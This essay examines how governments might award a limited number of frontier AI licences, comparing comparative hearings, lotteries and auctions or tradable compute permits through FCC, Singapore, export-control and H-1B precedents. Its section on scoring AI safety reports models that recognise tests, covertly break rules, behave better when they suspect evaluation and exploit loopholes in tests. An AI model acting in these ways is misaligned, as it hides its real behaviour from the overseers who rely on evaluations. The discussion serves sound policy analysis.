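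Most contests ended sooner but were still slow. The FCC also used comparative hearings for the first cellular telephone licences in the early 1980s, and told Congress in 1997 that these had taken an average of 720 days from application to grant. An AI developer would probably replace its model before a contest of that length ended, so the winning application would describe an outdated one.

The applicants paid for lawyers, engineers and expert witnesses, but the public may have lost more by waiting for the service. In 1991 the economists Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley estimated that delay in licensing cellular telephones had cost the United States $86 billion. Their figure covers the whole delay of a decade or more, most of which came before the hearings began, so the hearings caused only part of the loss.

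The system collapsed over one of its central criteria. The FCC gave credit to owners who promised to manage their stations themselves, because it expected them to be more attentive and know more about local needs. To earn this credit, applicants set up companies in which a local resident held the votes and promised to run the station, while investors without votes supplied most of the money.

Susan Bechtel lost a contest for an FM station in Delaware because she did not plan to run it herself. In *Bechtel v. FCC* (1993), a federal appeals court ruled that the preference for owner-managers was arbitrary. The FCC had applied it for 28 years without collecting evidence that it produced better stations, and did not require winners to keep running their stations permanently. The FCC suspended its comparative hearings the next year, and in 1997 Congress replaced them with auctions for most commercial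 stations.

An AI agency could easily make the same mistake. It might give extra points to a company with a safety expert on its board or a large safety team, but a company could hire these people to win the licence and then ignore them. After *Bechtel*, an American agency would be wise to collect evidence that high-scoring developers cause less harm.

That evidence would be hard to get. Disasters are rare, a cap leaves only a few companies to study, and nobody can observe how rejected applicants would have behaved with a licence. Smaller failures would provide more data. The incident reports that California and New York now require could show whether the companies with the best scores have fewer security breaches, although a company that looks harder for problems may report more of them.

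### Singapore's contests for data-centre capacity

Singapore has recently used comparative selection for data centres, the buildings that house AI chips, and decided much faster than the FCC did. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because of the land and energy they use, according to The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*. It lifted the pause in 2022 and has since released limited amounts of capacity through two competitions run by the Singapore Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

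Both competitions combined minimum standards with a broader judgement. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) sets out the first competition's rules. Applicants needed the top grade of an environmental certificate and had to keep total electricity use to at most 1.3 times that of their computing equipment. Officials also considered investment, benefits to Singapore's economy and improvements to its international connections.

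The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) describes stricter rules for the second competition. A data centre's total electricity use, including cooling and other overheads, could be at most 1.25 times what its computers used, a lower limit than before. At least half of the power had to come from approved green sources. Officials would also judge how far each proposal strengthened Singapore as a centre for AI. Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application* adds that applicants had to show how they would use AI to run the data centre, for example to predict equipment failures.

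Each competition attracted more than 20 proposals and produced four winners:

| | First competition | Second competition |
|---|---|---|
| Applications closed | 21 November 2022 | 31 March 2026 |
| Winners announced | 14 July 2023 | 21 August 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Winners | AirTrunk-ByteDance, Equinix, GDS, Microsoft | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel, ST Telemedia |

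The first decision took almost eight months from the closing date, and the second took less than five. Officials therefore do not need years to compare large, complicated proposals. The announcements mention no hearing at which rivals could challenge each other, and not holding one probably saved much time.

The drawback of this speed is that outsiders can learn little about why the winners won. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) praises the successful proposals for efficient cooling, plans for international connections and wider economic commitments. The Board's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) gives similar reasons and says officials assessed the proposals "holistically". Neither announcement gives scores or explains why any particular proposal lost, and the published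 criteria for the second competition have no weights.

The second competition offers some support for the claim that contests encourage applicants to exceed the minimum. The rules required at least 50 per cent green power, and the four winners promised more. But the announcement does not give the exact figures, so it is unclear how far they exceeded the minimum.

All four also had an established presence in Singapore. The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW* lists three existing data centres for Digital Realty, five for Equinix, six for ST Telemedia and eight for Keppel. Experience is a good reason to trust an applicant with a difficult project. But officials may also feel safer choosing companies they know, and criteria such as local partnerships tend to favour companies that have had time to form them. Nobody outside the government can tell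 how much each of these factors mattered without seeing the losing proposals.

Singapore also lets a company with a "uniquely differentiated" offer bypass the competition and approach the Economic Development Board under a separate scheme. This allows the government to accept an exceptional project between competitions, but it also means the company is not compared with its rivals. An AI agency with a similar power would face constant requests to use it.

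### Case-by-case review of chip exports

The United States gives its officials even more discretion over exports of AI chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, published a rule on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been able to rent computing power from data centres in other countries. According to the bureau's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions in this way.

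A supplier now needs an export licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of computing power) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this threshold notably low, since the previous administration's rule would have allowed exports of more than twice that amount without a licence.

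Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, so a data centre cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work between them. The rule also applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains a model for a Chinese company. Suppliers must find out who owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the Bureau will presume the supplier knows of a violation.

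The Bureau will review applications case by case with no starting presumption, so much depends on what officials choose to consider. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts this approach with direct sales to Chinese companies, which the Bureau mostly presumes it will refuse. The Bureau presumes, however, that it will approve most sales to the United Arab Emirates.

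The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that the rule does not specify those considerations for data centres. The Bureau will at least consider each country's own export controls and its cooperation with the United States under a separate licence requirement for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

More specific rules are possible. A January 2026 rule on sales of certain advanced chips to China and Macau allowed case-by-case review only for applicants who certified that they met a list of conditions, including a limit on the chips' performance (Federal Register, 2026). Exporters could check whether they met these conditions before applying.

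The November rule also abolished a scheme that came closer to the assessment that supporters of comparative selection want. From October 2024, the Bureau could approve foreign data centres in advance after a thorough review that included their physical security and cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway*. Suppliers could then ship chips to an approved site without a separate licence for each shipment.

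Vague criteria cause practical problems. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's publication, to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so the Bureau may not clarify its criteria much before the February deadline. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns that uncertainty about licences can delay projects, reduce income from customers and make loans riskier.

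The rule is only a partial example of comparative selection, because it sets no maximum number of licences and the Bureau does not have to rank applicants. But it illustrates the case for discretion, since a company with a harmless name may be a front for a military buyer, and intelligence agencies are more likely than an exporter to know. It also shows the danger of discretion, because a refused applicant that does not know the criteria will struggle to show that officials misapplied them.

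### Whether anyone can score AI safety

Broadcasting regulators could at least agree on what a station was supposed to do, but an AI agency would have to measure how dangerous a model might become. Researchers have not yet developed a reliable scale for that.

Two organisations have already tried to rank AI companies on safety. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published grades from a panel of independent experts, and SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, rated companies' management of risk out of 100. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. They disagreed about the next places:

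| Company | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35 |
| OpenAI | C | 33 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20 |
| xAI | D | 18 |
| Meta | D | 22 |

If a government had offered three licences to these companies, Google DeepMind would have won the third under the first ranking and Meta under the second. The organisations used different criteria, so neither necessarily made a mistake, but the choice of criteria would have decided who got that licence. SaferAI's top two were only two points apart, and a slight disagreement between assessors could easily erase that gap.

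These ratings cover companies' policies and practices. Officials would also want to test the models, and many existing tests are poorly suited to ranking. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for language models. Only 16 per cent used statistical methods to check whether differences between models could be due to chance. Officials who relied on the others could not know whether the highest-scoring model was actually better.

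Models can also recognise tests. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 records of conversations and tasks came from tests and which came from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

This matters if models behave better when they think someone is testing them. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut this behaviour in the o3 model from 13 per cent of tests to 0.4 per cent. But the researchers found that the model misbehaved less when it mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, so part of the improvement might not carry over to ordinary use. An official who saw only the fall to 0.4 per cent could have given the model too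 high a score.

The problem persists with newer models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models had become more likely to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

Officials can compare developers' security and compliance records with more confidence. They can hire specialists to attack each developer's network and see how far they get. They can also check whether each company fixed the problems found in earlier inspections and reported past incidents on time. This evidence does not prove that a model is safe, but it does not depend on how the model behaves in a test. A decision based on it would also be easier to defend in court than one based on a judgement about which company has the better safety culture.

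The evidence therefore supports broad categories better than exact rankings. An inspector may be able to separate excellent, adequate and poor security without being able to tell whether a developer deserves 81 points or 79.5. Officials could then justify choosing an excellent applicant over an adequate one. But if seven applicants were excellent and there were only five licences, officials would have no sound basis for choosing among them.

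## The case for drawing lots among qualified applicants

If seven developers qualify for five licences and officials cannot say which are better, a draw gives each a 71 per cent chance of getting one. Officials still decide who qualifies, as they do under the other methods. They then publish the list, draw five names in public and keep the other two as reserves in case a winner drops out.

AI licensing plans such as Smith's and Salvador's do not limit the number of licences, so they need no draw. The main arguments for lotteries come from philosophers and legal scholars writing about other subjects, such as the allocation of kidneys, public offices and child custody. Applying these arguments to AI developers is an extrapolation, as is applying lessons from US lotteries for telephone licences and work visas.

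### When random choice is fair

A draw ignores every difference between the people in it, which the political theorist Peter Stone calls the "sanitizing effect". Officials who draw names cannot favour a friend or the best applicant. Stone therefore concludes in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that lots are appropriate when the bad reasons they exclude from the decision outweigh the good ones.

A draw stops officials from choosing applicants for any reason, good or bad. With AI licences, the bad reasons could include that a developer gave money to the governing party, hired a former minister or criticised the current one. The good reasons are real differences in safety, which officials can probably judge only in broad categories. A draw among applicants in the same category would therefore exclude many bad reasons and few good ones, but a draw across categories would also exclude the safety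 differences that officials can judge.

Stone sets three conditions for a just allocation. Officials should treat like cases alike. When they cannot satisfy everyone, they should satisfy the strongest claims first. And they should not withhold something that would benefit one person without making anyone else worse off. Under the second condition, a developer with excellent security should not have to draw lots against one that barely passed. Under the third, an authority should not leave a licence unused because it cannot choose between applicants.

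Lots also make corruption harder. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, consider this the greatest benefit of choosing public officials by lot. A bribe cannot change the result of a properly run draw, although people can still bribe the winners afterwards. With licences, corruption could also occur before the draw, in the entry test. A minister who wanted to exclude a critical company would have to make it fail that test, which is harder than taking three points off its score in a contest, but still possible. In Illinois, losing applicants for cannabis licences went to court over who had qualified for the draws.

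The draw must also be random. In 2011 the US State Department cancelled the results of its annual lottery for permanent residence because a programming error had caused about 90 per cent of the winners to be drawn from the first two days of a month-long entry period.

Delannoi and colleagues call speed and low cost a "weak" reason for using lots, because neither depends on randomness. First come, first served is also quick, but it favours whoever hears about the licences first. Alphabetical order would be quicker still, but developers could change their names to move up the list.

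Another argument for drawing lots applies when two applicants have different kinds of merit. In *Random Justice* (1999), the legal scholar Neil Duxbury explored whether courts should sometimes decide by lot. One of his examples, according to Times Higher Education's *Play the lottery, win a million pounds or a legal ruling* (1999), is a judge who must decide which parent a teenage girl will live with. The mother has a demanding career and a splendid house near good schools, but sometimes gets on badly with her daughter. The father lives modestly, has more time and gets on well with her. The girl has no clear preference. The judge must do what is best for her, but has no common scale for comparing these advantages.

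An AI agency could face a similar choice between a developer that is better at preventing theft and one that is better at testing its models.

Duxbury raises objections to his own idea. A parent who loses on the toss of a coin may feel that the court did not take the case seriously. People also want a decision that someone has made and can explain. But a long hearing can expose a family's private life and end with stated reasons that are not the real ones. In the end he proposes only that some judges could work to a deadline and draw lots if they had not reached a decision by then. An AI agency could do the same by giving its assessors 60 days to find a relevant difference between the last few applicants.

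A draw can give losers a reason for the result, though not an explanation of what they did wrong. Spiekermann (2022) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that, besides having an equal chance, a loser must be able to hear, truthfully, that the result could easily have gone the other way. A public draw meets that standard. It also avoids labelling the losers as unsafe, which could drive away their customers.

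Fairness to applicants matters less in AI licensing than in philosophers' usual examples. When two equally sick patients draw lots for one kidney, the one who loses may die. A review of *The Luck of the Draw* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* argues that even a justified draw leaves that patient with an unfair disadvantage. A developer that loses a draw for a licence loses money, and has no comparable claim to the licence. The stronger reason to draw lots for AI licences is to protect the public, which would suffer if a minister gave dangerous technology to friends.

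### The cellular telephone lotteries

The FCC awarded licences by lot on a large scale in the 1980s. It planned two cellular telephone licences in each of 734 local markets, one for a local telephone company and one for a newcomer. After using comparative hearings in the first 30 markets, it still had 1,408 licences to award.

The FCC needed permission from Congress to replace hearings with lotteries, because *Ashbacker* had given competing applicants a right to a hearing. Congress authorised lotteries in a budget act in 1981 and amended the law in 1982. The FCC had also asked for the power to hold auctions, but Congress refused. The first cellular lottery took place in 1984.

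According to *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett, 1998), each US citizen could enter the lottery once per market, and every newcomer had to show it had the money and technical ability to build a network. But businesses known as application mills prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for thousands of people who had never run a telephone company.

Entering the FCC's lotteries cost little. Kwerel and Williams write in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum* that application mills sold a standard application at a modest price. The FCC charged no fee until 1987, and only $230 for a cellular application in 1993.

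The FCC received nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. *The FCC voted to speed up cellular licensing* (Los Angeles Times, November 1985) reported that boxes of applications had lined the hallways at the agency's headquarters during the previous round, and that the FCC would not set dates for the next one until it had found somewhere to store the paper.

The entry test failed partly because it tested documents, and an application mill could copy the same convincing plan for each customer. The FCC also considered many objections to an applicant only after that applicant had won, and held another draw if the objection succeeded. This saved it from examining thousands of losing applications but let unqualified people enter.

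Many winners sold their licences. Economists often cite a partnership that won the licence for Cape Cod in 1989 and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell for about $41 million. The economist Paul Milgrom, quoted in a Penn State paper, describes many winners as simple speculators. Companies that wanted to run networks had to find these people and buy them out, one small area at a time. Milgrom says this fragmentation delayed nationwide mobile service.

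The lotteries were faster than the 720-day hearings but slower than the auctions that followed. Gregson, in *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*, gives the FCC's average times from application to award as 412 days for lotteries and 233 for auctions. Drawing the names took very little of the 412 days compared with handling the applications and checking the winners.

Congress authorised auctions in August 1993, as the FCC's *Second Report and Order* (1994) records. The first auction, in July 1994, sold ten licences for $617 million in five days. The FCC continued to use lotteries for some older applications until Congress ended its power to do so.

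The FCC had disqualified some lottery winners but had not yet chosen replacements. It cancelled the remaining applications and kept the filing fees of about $200, according to RCR Wireless. Three of the disqualified winners, who had broken the rules on foreign ownership, lobbied Congress, which passed a law giving them their licences.

Hazlett criticises the FCC's lotteries but accepts that they took politics out of the choice of winners, so their failure is not evidence that lots allow favouritism. The lotteries failed because the licences were valuable, the entry test was easy to pass and winners could resell immediately. An AI agency could change all three conditions, though a frontier licence would probably be worth far more than a licence for Cape Cod.

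### How the cost of entry determines the number of applicants

Suppose a licence is worth *V* and entering the draw costs *c*. With *n* applicants, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning, so an entry is worth *V*/*n* on average. Entering is profitable as long as *V*/*n* is greater than *c*, so people will keep entering until there are *V*/*c* applicants.

If the licence is worth $100 million and an entry costs $50,000, up to 2,000 applicants will enter. If 2,000 enter, they will together spend $100 million, the entire value of the licence. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means spending money to obtain a valuable right without producing anything.

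Now suppose that the authority requires a safety file that costs $5 million to prepare. Entry stops at 20 applicants, who again spend $100 million in total, but the money now pays for tests and security instead of 2,000 sets of forms. Some of that work is useful even if the applicant loses. Better security against theft, for example, also protects the company's existing models.

The result depends on the file costing every applicant $5 million. If a consultant can write a convincing one for $50,000, there will be 2,000 applicants again. The authority would therefore have to inspect applicants' security directly, which requires expert staff it may not have. Even with only 20 applicants, 19 would lose the draw, and any work they had done that only a licence holder could use would be wasted.

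The authority could instead charge a $5 million entry fee, which would also limit the number of applicants to 20 and would raise $100 million for the government. That money is not wasted in the same way, but such a draw is close to selling the licence.

A refundable deposit has a weaker effect. If the authority held $5 million for a year and an applicant could otherwise earn 5 per cent on it, entering would cost only $250,000. Up to 400 applicants would then find entering worthwhile, if they could raise the $5 million.

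The cellular lotteries fit the calculation only roughly. Hazlett puts the waste at between $500 million and $1 billion, or about $1,250 to $2,500 per application. He thinks the Treasury lost several times as much by giving the licences away. Together, applicants therefore seem to have spent much less than the licences were worth. A likely reason is that each person could enter only once in each market, so the mills' customers could not keep adding entries until no profit was left.

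### The H-1B visa lottery

A limit of one entry works only if the authority can tell who is entering. The American work visa lottery is a good test of this, because the government changed how it counted entries.

The H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign specialists temporarily. The annual limit is 65,000, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees, as CalChamber's *H-1B Visa Updates* explains. Employers first submit a short electronic registration for each candidate. If there are too many registrations, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a draw, and employers can submit full petitions for the candidates selected.

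Until 2024, USCIS drew lots among registrations rather than candidates. An employer could register a candidate only once, but several employers could register the same candidate for $10 each. In the lottery for the 2024 fiscal year, held in 2023, about 25 per cent of eligible registrations were selected. A candidate with one registration therefore had a 25 per cent chance, while a candidate with five had a chance of about 1 − 0.75^5, or 76 per cent, of being selected at least once.

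For the next lottery, in March 2024, USCIS started to draw people, whom it identified by their passports. Extra registrations no longer improved a candidate's chances. USCIS's own figures show the effect:

| | 2023 lottery | 2024 lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
| Registrations for people with more than one | 408,891 | 47,314 |
| Different people, approximately | 446,000 | 442,000 |

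Registrations fell by 38 per cent, while the number of people hardly changed. This is strong evidence that the extra registrations were attempts to improve the odds and that the new rule removed most of the reason for them.

In 2025 the registration fee rose from $10 to $215, and eligible registrations fell again, to 343,981. The higher fee probably discouraged some employers, but demand for foreign workers may also have weakened, so it is unclear how much of the fall the fee caused.

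This rule would be harder to apply to AI companies, because creating a subsidiary is easier than obtaining another passport. An AI agency would have to count owners rather than companies, and decide what counts as ownership. Google, for instance, develops AI and owns part of Anthropic. If both companies entered a draw, Google would have an interest in two tickets. Allowing only one to enter could be unfair to Anthropic's other shareholders, while allowing both would encourage large investors to buy stakes in as many applicants as possible.

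### Giving some applicants better odds

The government changed the H-1B lottery again, replacing equal chances with a weighted draw. The final rule was published on 29 December 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *Year-End Immigration Alerts* (2025). It took effect on 27 February 2026, before that year's lottery.

Each candidate now receives one to four entries in the draw, depending on how the salary offered compares with others for the same occupation and area. The Department of Homeland Security estimated that candidates at the highest wage level would have a 61 per cent chance of selection and those at the lowest 15 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for everyone in an equal draw. In a statement quoted by Foley, the government said the weighting would favour skilled workers, keep visas available at every wage level and discourage employers from using them for low-paid jobs.

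Weighting the lottery by salary level creates new ways to cheat. An employer could offer a salary just above the boundary between two levels, or claim that the job was in a cheaper area where the same salary counted as a higher level. The rule closes one loophole by applying the lowest level when several employers register the same person at different levels.

The legal basis for weights is less settled. Under the immigration statute, the government must issue these visas in the order employers file petitions. In 2017 a federal court in Oregon nevertheless upheld a lottery that gave equal odds to petitions arriving at about the same time. In January 2021 the first Trump administration adopted a rule that would have selected registrations by wage level, highest first. A federal court in California struck it down that September because the official who approved it had not held office lawfully.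 The court therefore did not decide whether the statute allowed wages to influence selection.

Lawyers expected challenges to the new rule too. Miller Mayer's *DHS Finalizes H-1B ‘Weighted Selection’ Rule Without Changes* (2025) notes that the department received 17,000 comments on its proposal and changed nothing. But the lawsuits described in Akin Gump's *Major H-1B Visa Changes* concern a separate $100,000 fee for new petitions. A federal judge in Washington upheld that fee on 23 December 2025, and the US Chamber of Commerce appealed. Employers pay the fee after they are selected, so it reduces the value of being selected rather than raising the cost of entering.

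Congress could avoid some of these disputes over AI licences by putting the draw and the weights in the statute. It did something similar in 1982, when it amended the FCC's lottery powers and required that draws for mass-media licences give better odds to minority-owned applicants and to those with few other media interests.

A weighted draw for AI licences could use the broad categories that officials can judge. Suppose that four developers with excellent security and four with adequate security compete for one licence. In an equal draw, the chance that the winner has excellent security is 50 per cent. If each developer with excellent security has three tickets and each of the others has one, that chance rises to 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent. Officials would still have no influence over which of the four developers with excellent security won.

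There are two reasons to give the adequate developers some chance, even though Stone's condition that the strongest claims come first would limit the draw to the excellent ones. The agency may have put some developers in the wrong category, and a strict boundary treats two nearly identical companies very differently if one is just above it and the other just below. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, criticises such thresholds in decisions based on algorithmic predictions and argues that lotteries are sometimes fairer even when people's claims are not exactly equal.

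Her argument concerns fairness to the people being judged. An AI licence also affects everyone an unsafe model might harm, so there is less reason to be generous to doubtful applicants. A weighted draw makes sense only if every developer in it has passed a test the government trusts.

### The risk of choosing a less safe developer

The main objection to drawing lots is that a less safe developer may win over a safer one. Supporters can reply that the entry test should be strict enough to make any winner acceptable.

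Suppose seven developers pass the test for five licences, and their annual risks of causing a disaster are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.7 per cent. Officials who could rank them perfectly would choose the five safest, with a combined risk of about 1.5 per cent. Five chosen at random would have a combined risk of about 2 per cent on average, half a percentage point more. If the test excluded every developer with a risk above 0.5 per cent, only the five safest would pass and officials would not need a draw. These figures are invented, but they show that a stricter test reduces the differences in risk among the developers in the draw.

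Officials also make mistakes when they rank applicants. In the example of applicants A and B, scoring errors meant that the better one won only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent in a draw. Whether those 12 percentage points justify a long contest depends on how much safer the better developer is. They do if one developer poses a small risk and the other a large one, but in that case a reasonable entry test should already have excluded the worse developer.

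A strict qualifying test depends on the same unreliable measurements as a ranking, and if it misses an important danger, the draw will not correct the mistake. Officials may also have useful suspicions about a developer that they cannot prove. In a contest, they could give that developer a lower score, but in a draw they would have to either exclude it or let it compete on equal terms.

An equal draw gives developers no reason to exceed the qualifying standard. Weighting the draw towards stronger applicants or raising the standard before each draw would restore some of that incentive, but both depend on officials being able to recognise real improvements.

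A lottery may also produce a bad combination of winners. Five developers could each be safe but all rent their computers from the same cloud company, so one break-in could expose every licensed model. Officials choosing a group could avoid this. An agency running a lottery could set a limit in advance, such as two winners per cloud company, and skip any name drawn that would exceed the limit.

The most serious remaining problem is continuity. If seven equally good developers entered a new draw for five licences every two years, each would have a 36 per cent chance of winning three times in a row. A developer might hesitate to build a secure data centre that it could use for only two years. Its customers could also lose a service they relied on even though the developer had done nothing wrong. The government could instead renew licences for developers with good safety records and draw lots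 only for vacant places, but the first winners would then keep an advantage they had won by luck.

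## The case for selling licences or trading permits

Many winners of the cellular lotteries sold their licences to telephone companies and kept the money. In an auction, the companies pay the government instead.

A tradable permit gives its holder the right to do a fixed amount of a capped activity, such as using a certain quantity of training compute, and the holder may sell that right. The government sets the total, but companies decide by trading who uses it.

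### Coase and the sale of radio frequencies

The economist Ronald Coase made the classic case for selling licences in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). At the time, the FCC gave frequencies away, often after comparative hearings. The FCC's defenders said that officials had to choose the users because frequencies were scarce and stations interfered with each other. Coase answered that almost everything of value is scarce, including land, and that people usually buy it without a commission's permission. He argued that interference was a reason to define each user's rights clearly, but did not require officials to choose the users.

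In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase lists the police, a taxi service, an oil company, a film producer and a broadcaster as possible users of the same frequency. He thought such variety made prices especially useful. An official has no obvious way to compare an oil survey with a taxi service, but each company has some idea what the frequency is worth to it.

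Coase also wanted users to be able to trade their rights. If a taxi firm held a frequency that was worth more to an oil company, the oil company could buy it. The first allocation would therefore matter less, provided the rights were clear and bargaining was easy.

When Ronald Coase proposed selling rights to use radio spectrum at an FCC hearing in 1959, a commissioner asked whether the proposal was a joke. Congress did not authorise auctions until 1993. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, say that auctions have since become the normal way to award American wireless licences. They estimate, by a rule of thumb, that auctions have avoided about $17 billion in losses.

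Coase's argument is weaker for AI because a disaster caused by an AI model could harm millions of people who had no part in any sale. Two radio stations that interfere with each other, by contrast, can identify the problem and negotiate. An auction can show which developers value a licence most, but the number of licences that is safe to issue has to be determined another way.

### The first spectrum auctions

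The FCC's first auction, in July 1994, offered ten nationwide licences for advanced paging services. Bidding on all ten opened at the same time and stayed open until a round passed with no new bids on any of them. After each round the FCC announced the highest bid for each licence, and any new bid had to exceed it by a minimum amount. The auction lasted 47 rounds, and six of the 29 bidders won licences.

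The simultaneous ascending auction helps companies that want several licences or would accept any of several. A company outbid on one licence can bid on another while both are still on sale. If the FCC had sold the licences one by one, bidders would have had to guess the prices of later ones. The FCC's activity rules also stopped companies from waiting until the end to bid, because a bidder that did not keep bidding lost the right to bid later.

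The first auction raised ten times what the Congressional Budget Office had predicted, according to a footnote in Li (2014), an early draft of the car-licence study *Better Lucky Than Rich*. Governments have since used the design to allocate more than $100 billion of spectrum, according to Luohan Academy's *Teaching Old Markets New Tricks*.

The FCC also had to keep out the casual applicants who had flooded its lotteries. Its standard deposit was two cents per megahertz for each person in the licence area, so a company that wanted 30 megahertz in a region of a million people had to put down $600,000 before bidding. Soon after the auction, winners had to raise their payment to 20 per cent of the price. If a winner then failed to pay and the licence resold for less, the winner owed the difference plus a penalty.

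A company might still buy a licence to keep it from a rival. The FCC therefore required winners to build networks. A nationwide paging company had to serve 37.5 per cent of the population within five years and 75 per cent within ten, or cover a set area. A company that did neither could lose its licence.

Congress also wanted small businesses to have a chance. In a second paging auction in 1994, businesses owned by women or minorities got a 40 per cent discount on some licences and could pay in instalments. After a Supreme Court decision in 1995 made racial preferences harder to defend, the FCC based its discounts on company size instead. It reserved one set of mobile telephone licences for smaller companies and let them pay over ten years, but the largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt.

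An AI agency could copy most of this. It could restrict bidding to developers that had passed a safety test, take a deposit from each, and require winners to use their licences within, say, 18 months or return them. The main lesson from the instalment plan is to collect the money early, because a company that pays later can bid in the hope that the licence will turn out to be worth more, and default if it does not.

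### Christoph's permits for computing power

Joel Christoph proposed a market of this kind for AI in an article for the World Economic Forum, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026). He based the proposal on the European Union's carbon market, which has capped emissions and let polluters trade permits since 2005.

A regulator would first decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need permits to cover the compute they used, and could buy them from each other. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and rising penalties, so it would not have to watch every run as it happened.

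The number of permits for each run would also depend on its risk. Independent evaluators would assess the developer's safeguards and the potential for misuse, and the regulator would turn their findings into a multiplier.

Suppose permits cost $100 million per 10^26 operations and two developers each plan a run of 2 × 10^26. The more careful one has a multiplier of 0.8, so it needs permits for 1.6 × 10^26 operations and pays $160 million. The other has a multiplier of 1.5 and pays $300 million. It could save $140 million by matching its rival's safeguards, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on them.

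This incentive depends on the price of permits. If the regulator issued too many and the price fell to $10 million, better safeguards would save the second developer only $14 million. Christoph notes that early over-allocation made prices crash in the European carbon market. Emissions covered by the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent, although other policies and cheaper renewable energy also helped.

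The multiplier is the weakest part of the plan, because it requires someone to score AI safety. But a scoring error does less harm here than in comparative selection. If an evaluator wrongly sets a developer's multiplier at 1.1 instead of 1.0, the developer pays 10 per cent more for its permits, whereas an error of that size in comparative selection could lose it the licence. The regulator could also use a few broad categories of risk instead of exact scores.

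Christoph's strongest point is that compute is easy to count, since cloud providers already measure customers' use to bill them. But he accepts that "compute is not harm", and that developers might split a large run into smaller ones to stay under the threshold. He also worries that governments could use the monitoring system to spy on private research. As with any limit based on compute, the regulator would have to keep adjusting the cap or the multipliers as training methods improved.

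The regulator would auction at least some of the permits. Christoph would spend the revenue on audits, testing facilities and other safety work in countries that lack them. Most of these countries now depend on a few others for chips and cloud computing. The funding might persuade some of them to join, but it would also give them a financial interest in high permit prices or many sales. Groups of countries could also accept each other's audits, so that developers would not have to repeat them.

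The article is short and does not propose a cap, a price, a formula for the multiplier or the number of permits the regulator should auction at the start. A separate paper, *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), also applies emissions trading to AI, but its stated aims are efficiency, accessibility and sustainability.

### Choosing between bids for different numbers of permits

Risk multipliers complicate an auction because the highest bidder may no longer win. Suppose three developers bid for the regulator's two permits. A values its training run at $300 million, B at $200 million and C at $120 million.

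| Winners | Total if A needs one permit | Total if A needs two permits |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | $500 million | Not enough permits |
| A and C | $420 million | Not enough permits |
| B and C | $320 million | $320 million |
| A alone | $300 million | $300 million |

Suppose developers A, B and C each bid to carry out one run, and two permits are available. If each run needs one permit, A and B win. If A's run is riskier and needs two, the regulator can license either A alone or both B and C. It accepts the set of bids with the highest total, so B and C win because their combined bids exceed A's, even though A values its run more than either of them does. Requiring a second permit makes A take into account that its extra risk uses up room another developer could have used.

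The regulator must let A make a single bid for both permits that wins either both or neither. Otherwise A might win only one and pay for a permit it cannot use. Spectrum bidders face the same risk when they need several licences to build a network.

The regulator must also decide what the winners pay. In the simple case it could charge A and B the highest losing bid, $120 million each. A bidder then has little to gain from understating its value, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

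In the second case, B could have won with a bid of $180 million, because C's $120 million would have brought their total to A's $300 million. Likewise, C could have won with $100 million. If each paid only that minimum, the regulator would receive $280 million after turning down $300 million from A. It could defend accepting less as necessary to get honest bids, but it might prefer a rule that makes B and C pay at least $300 million between them.

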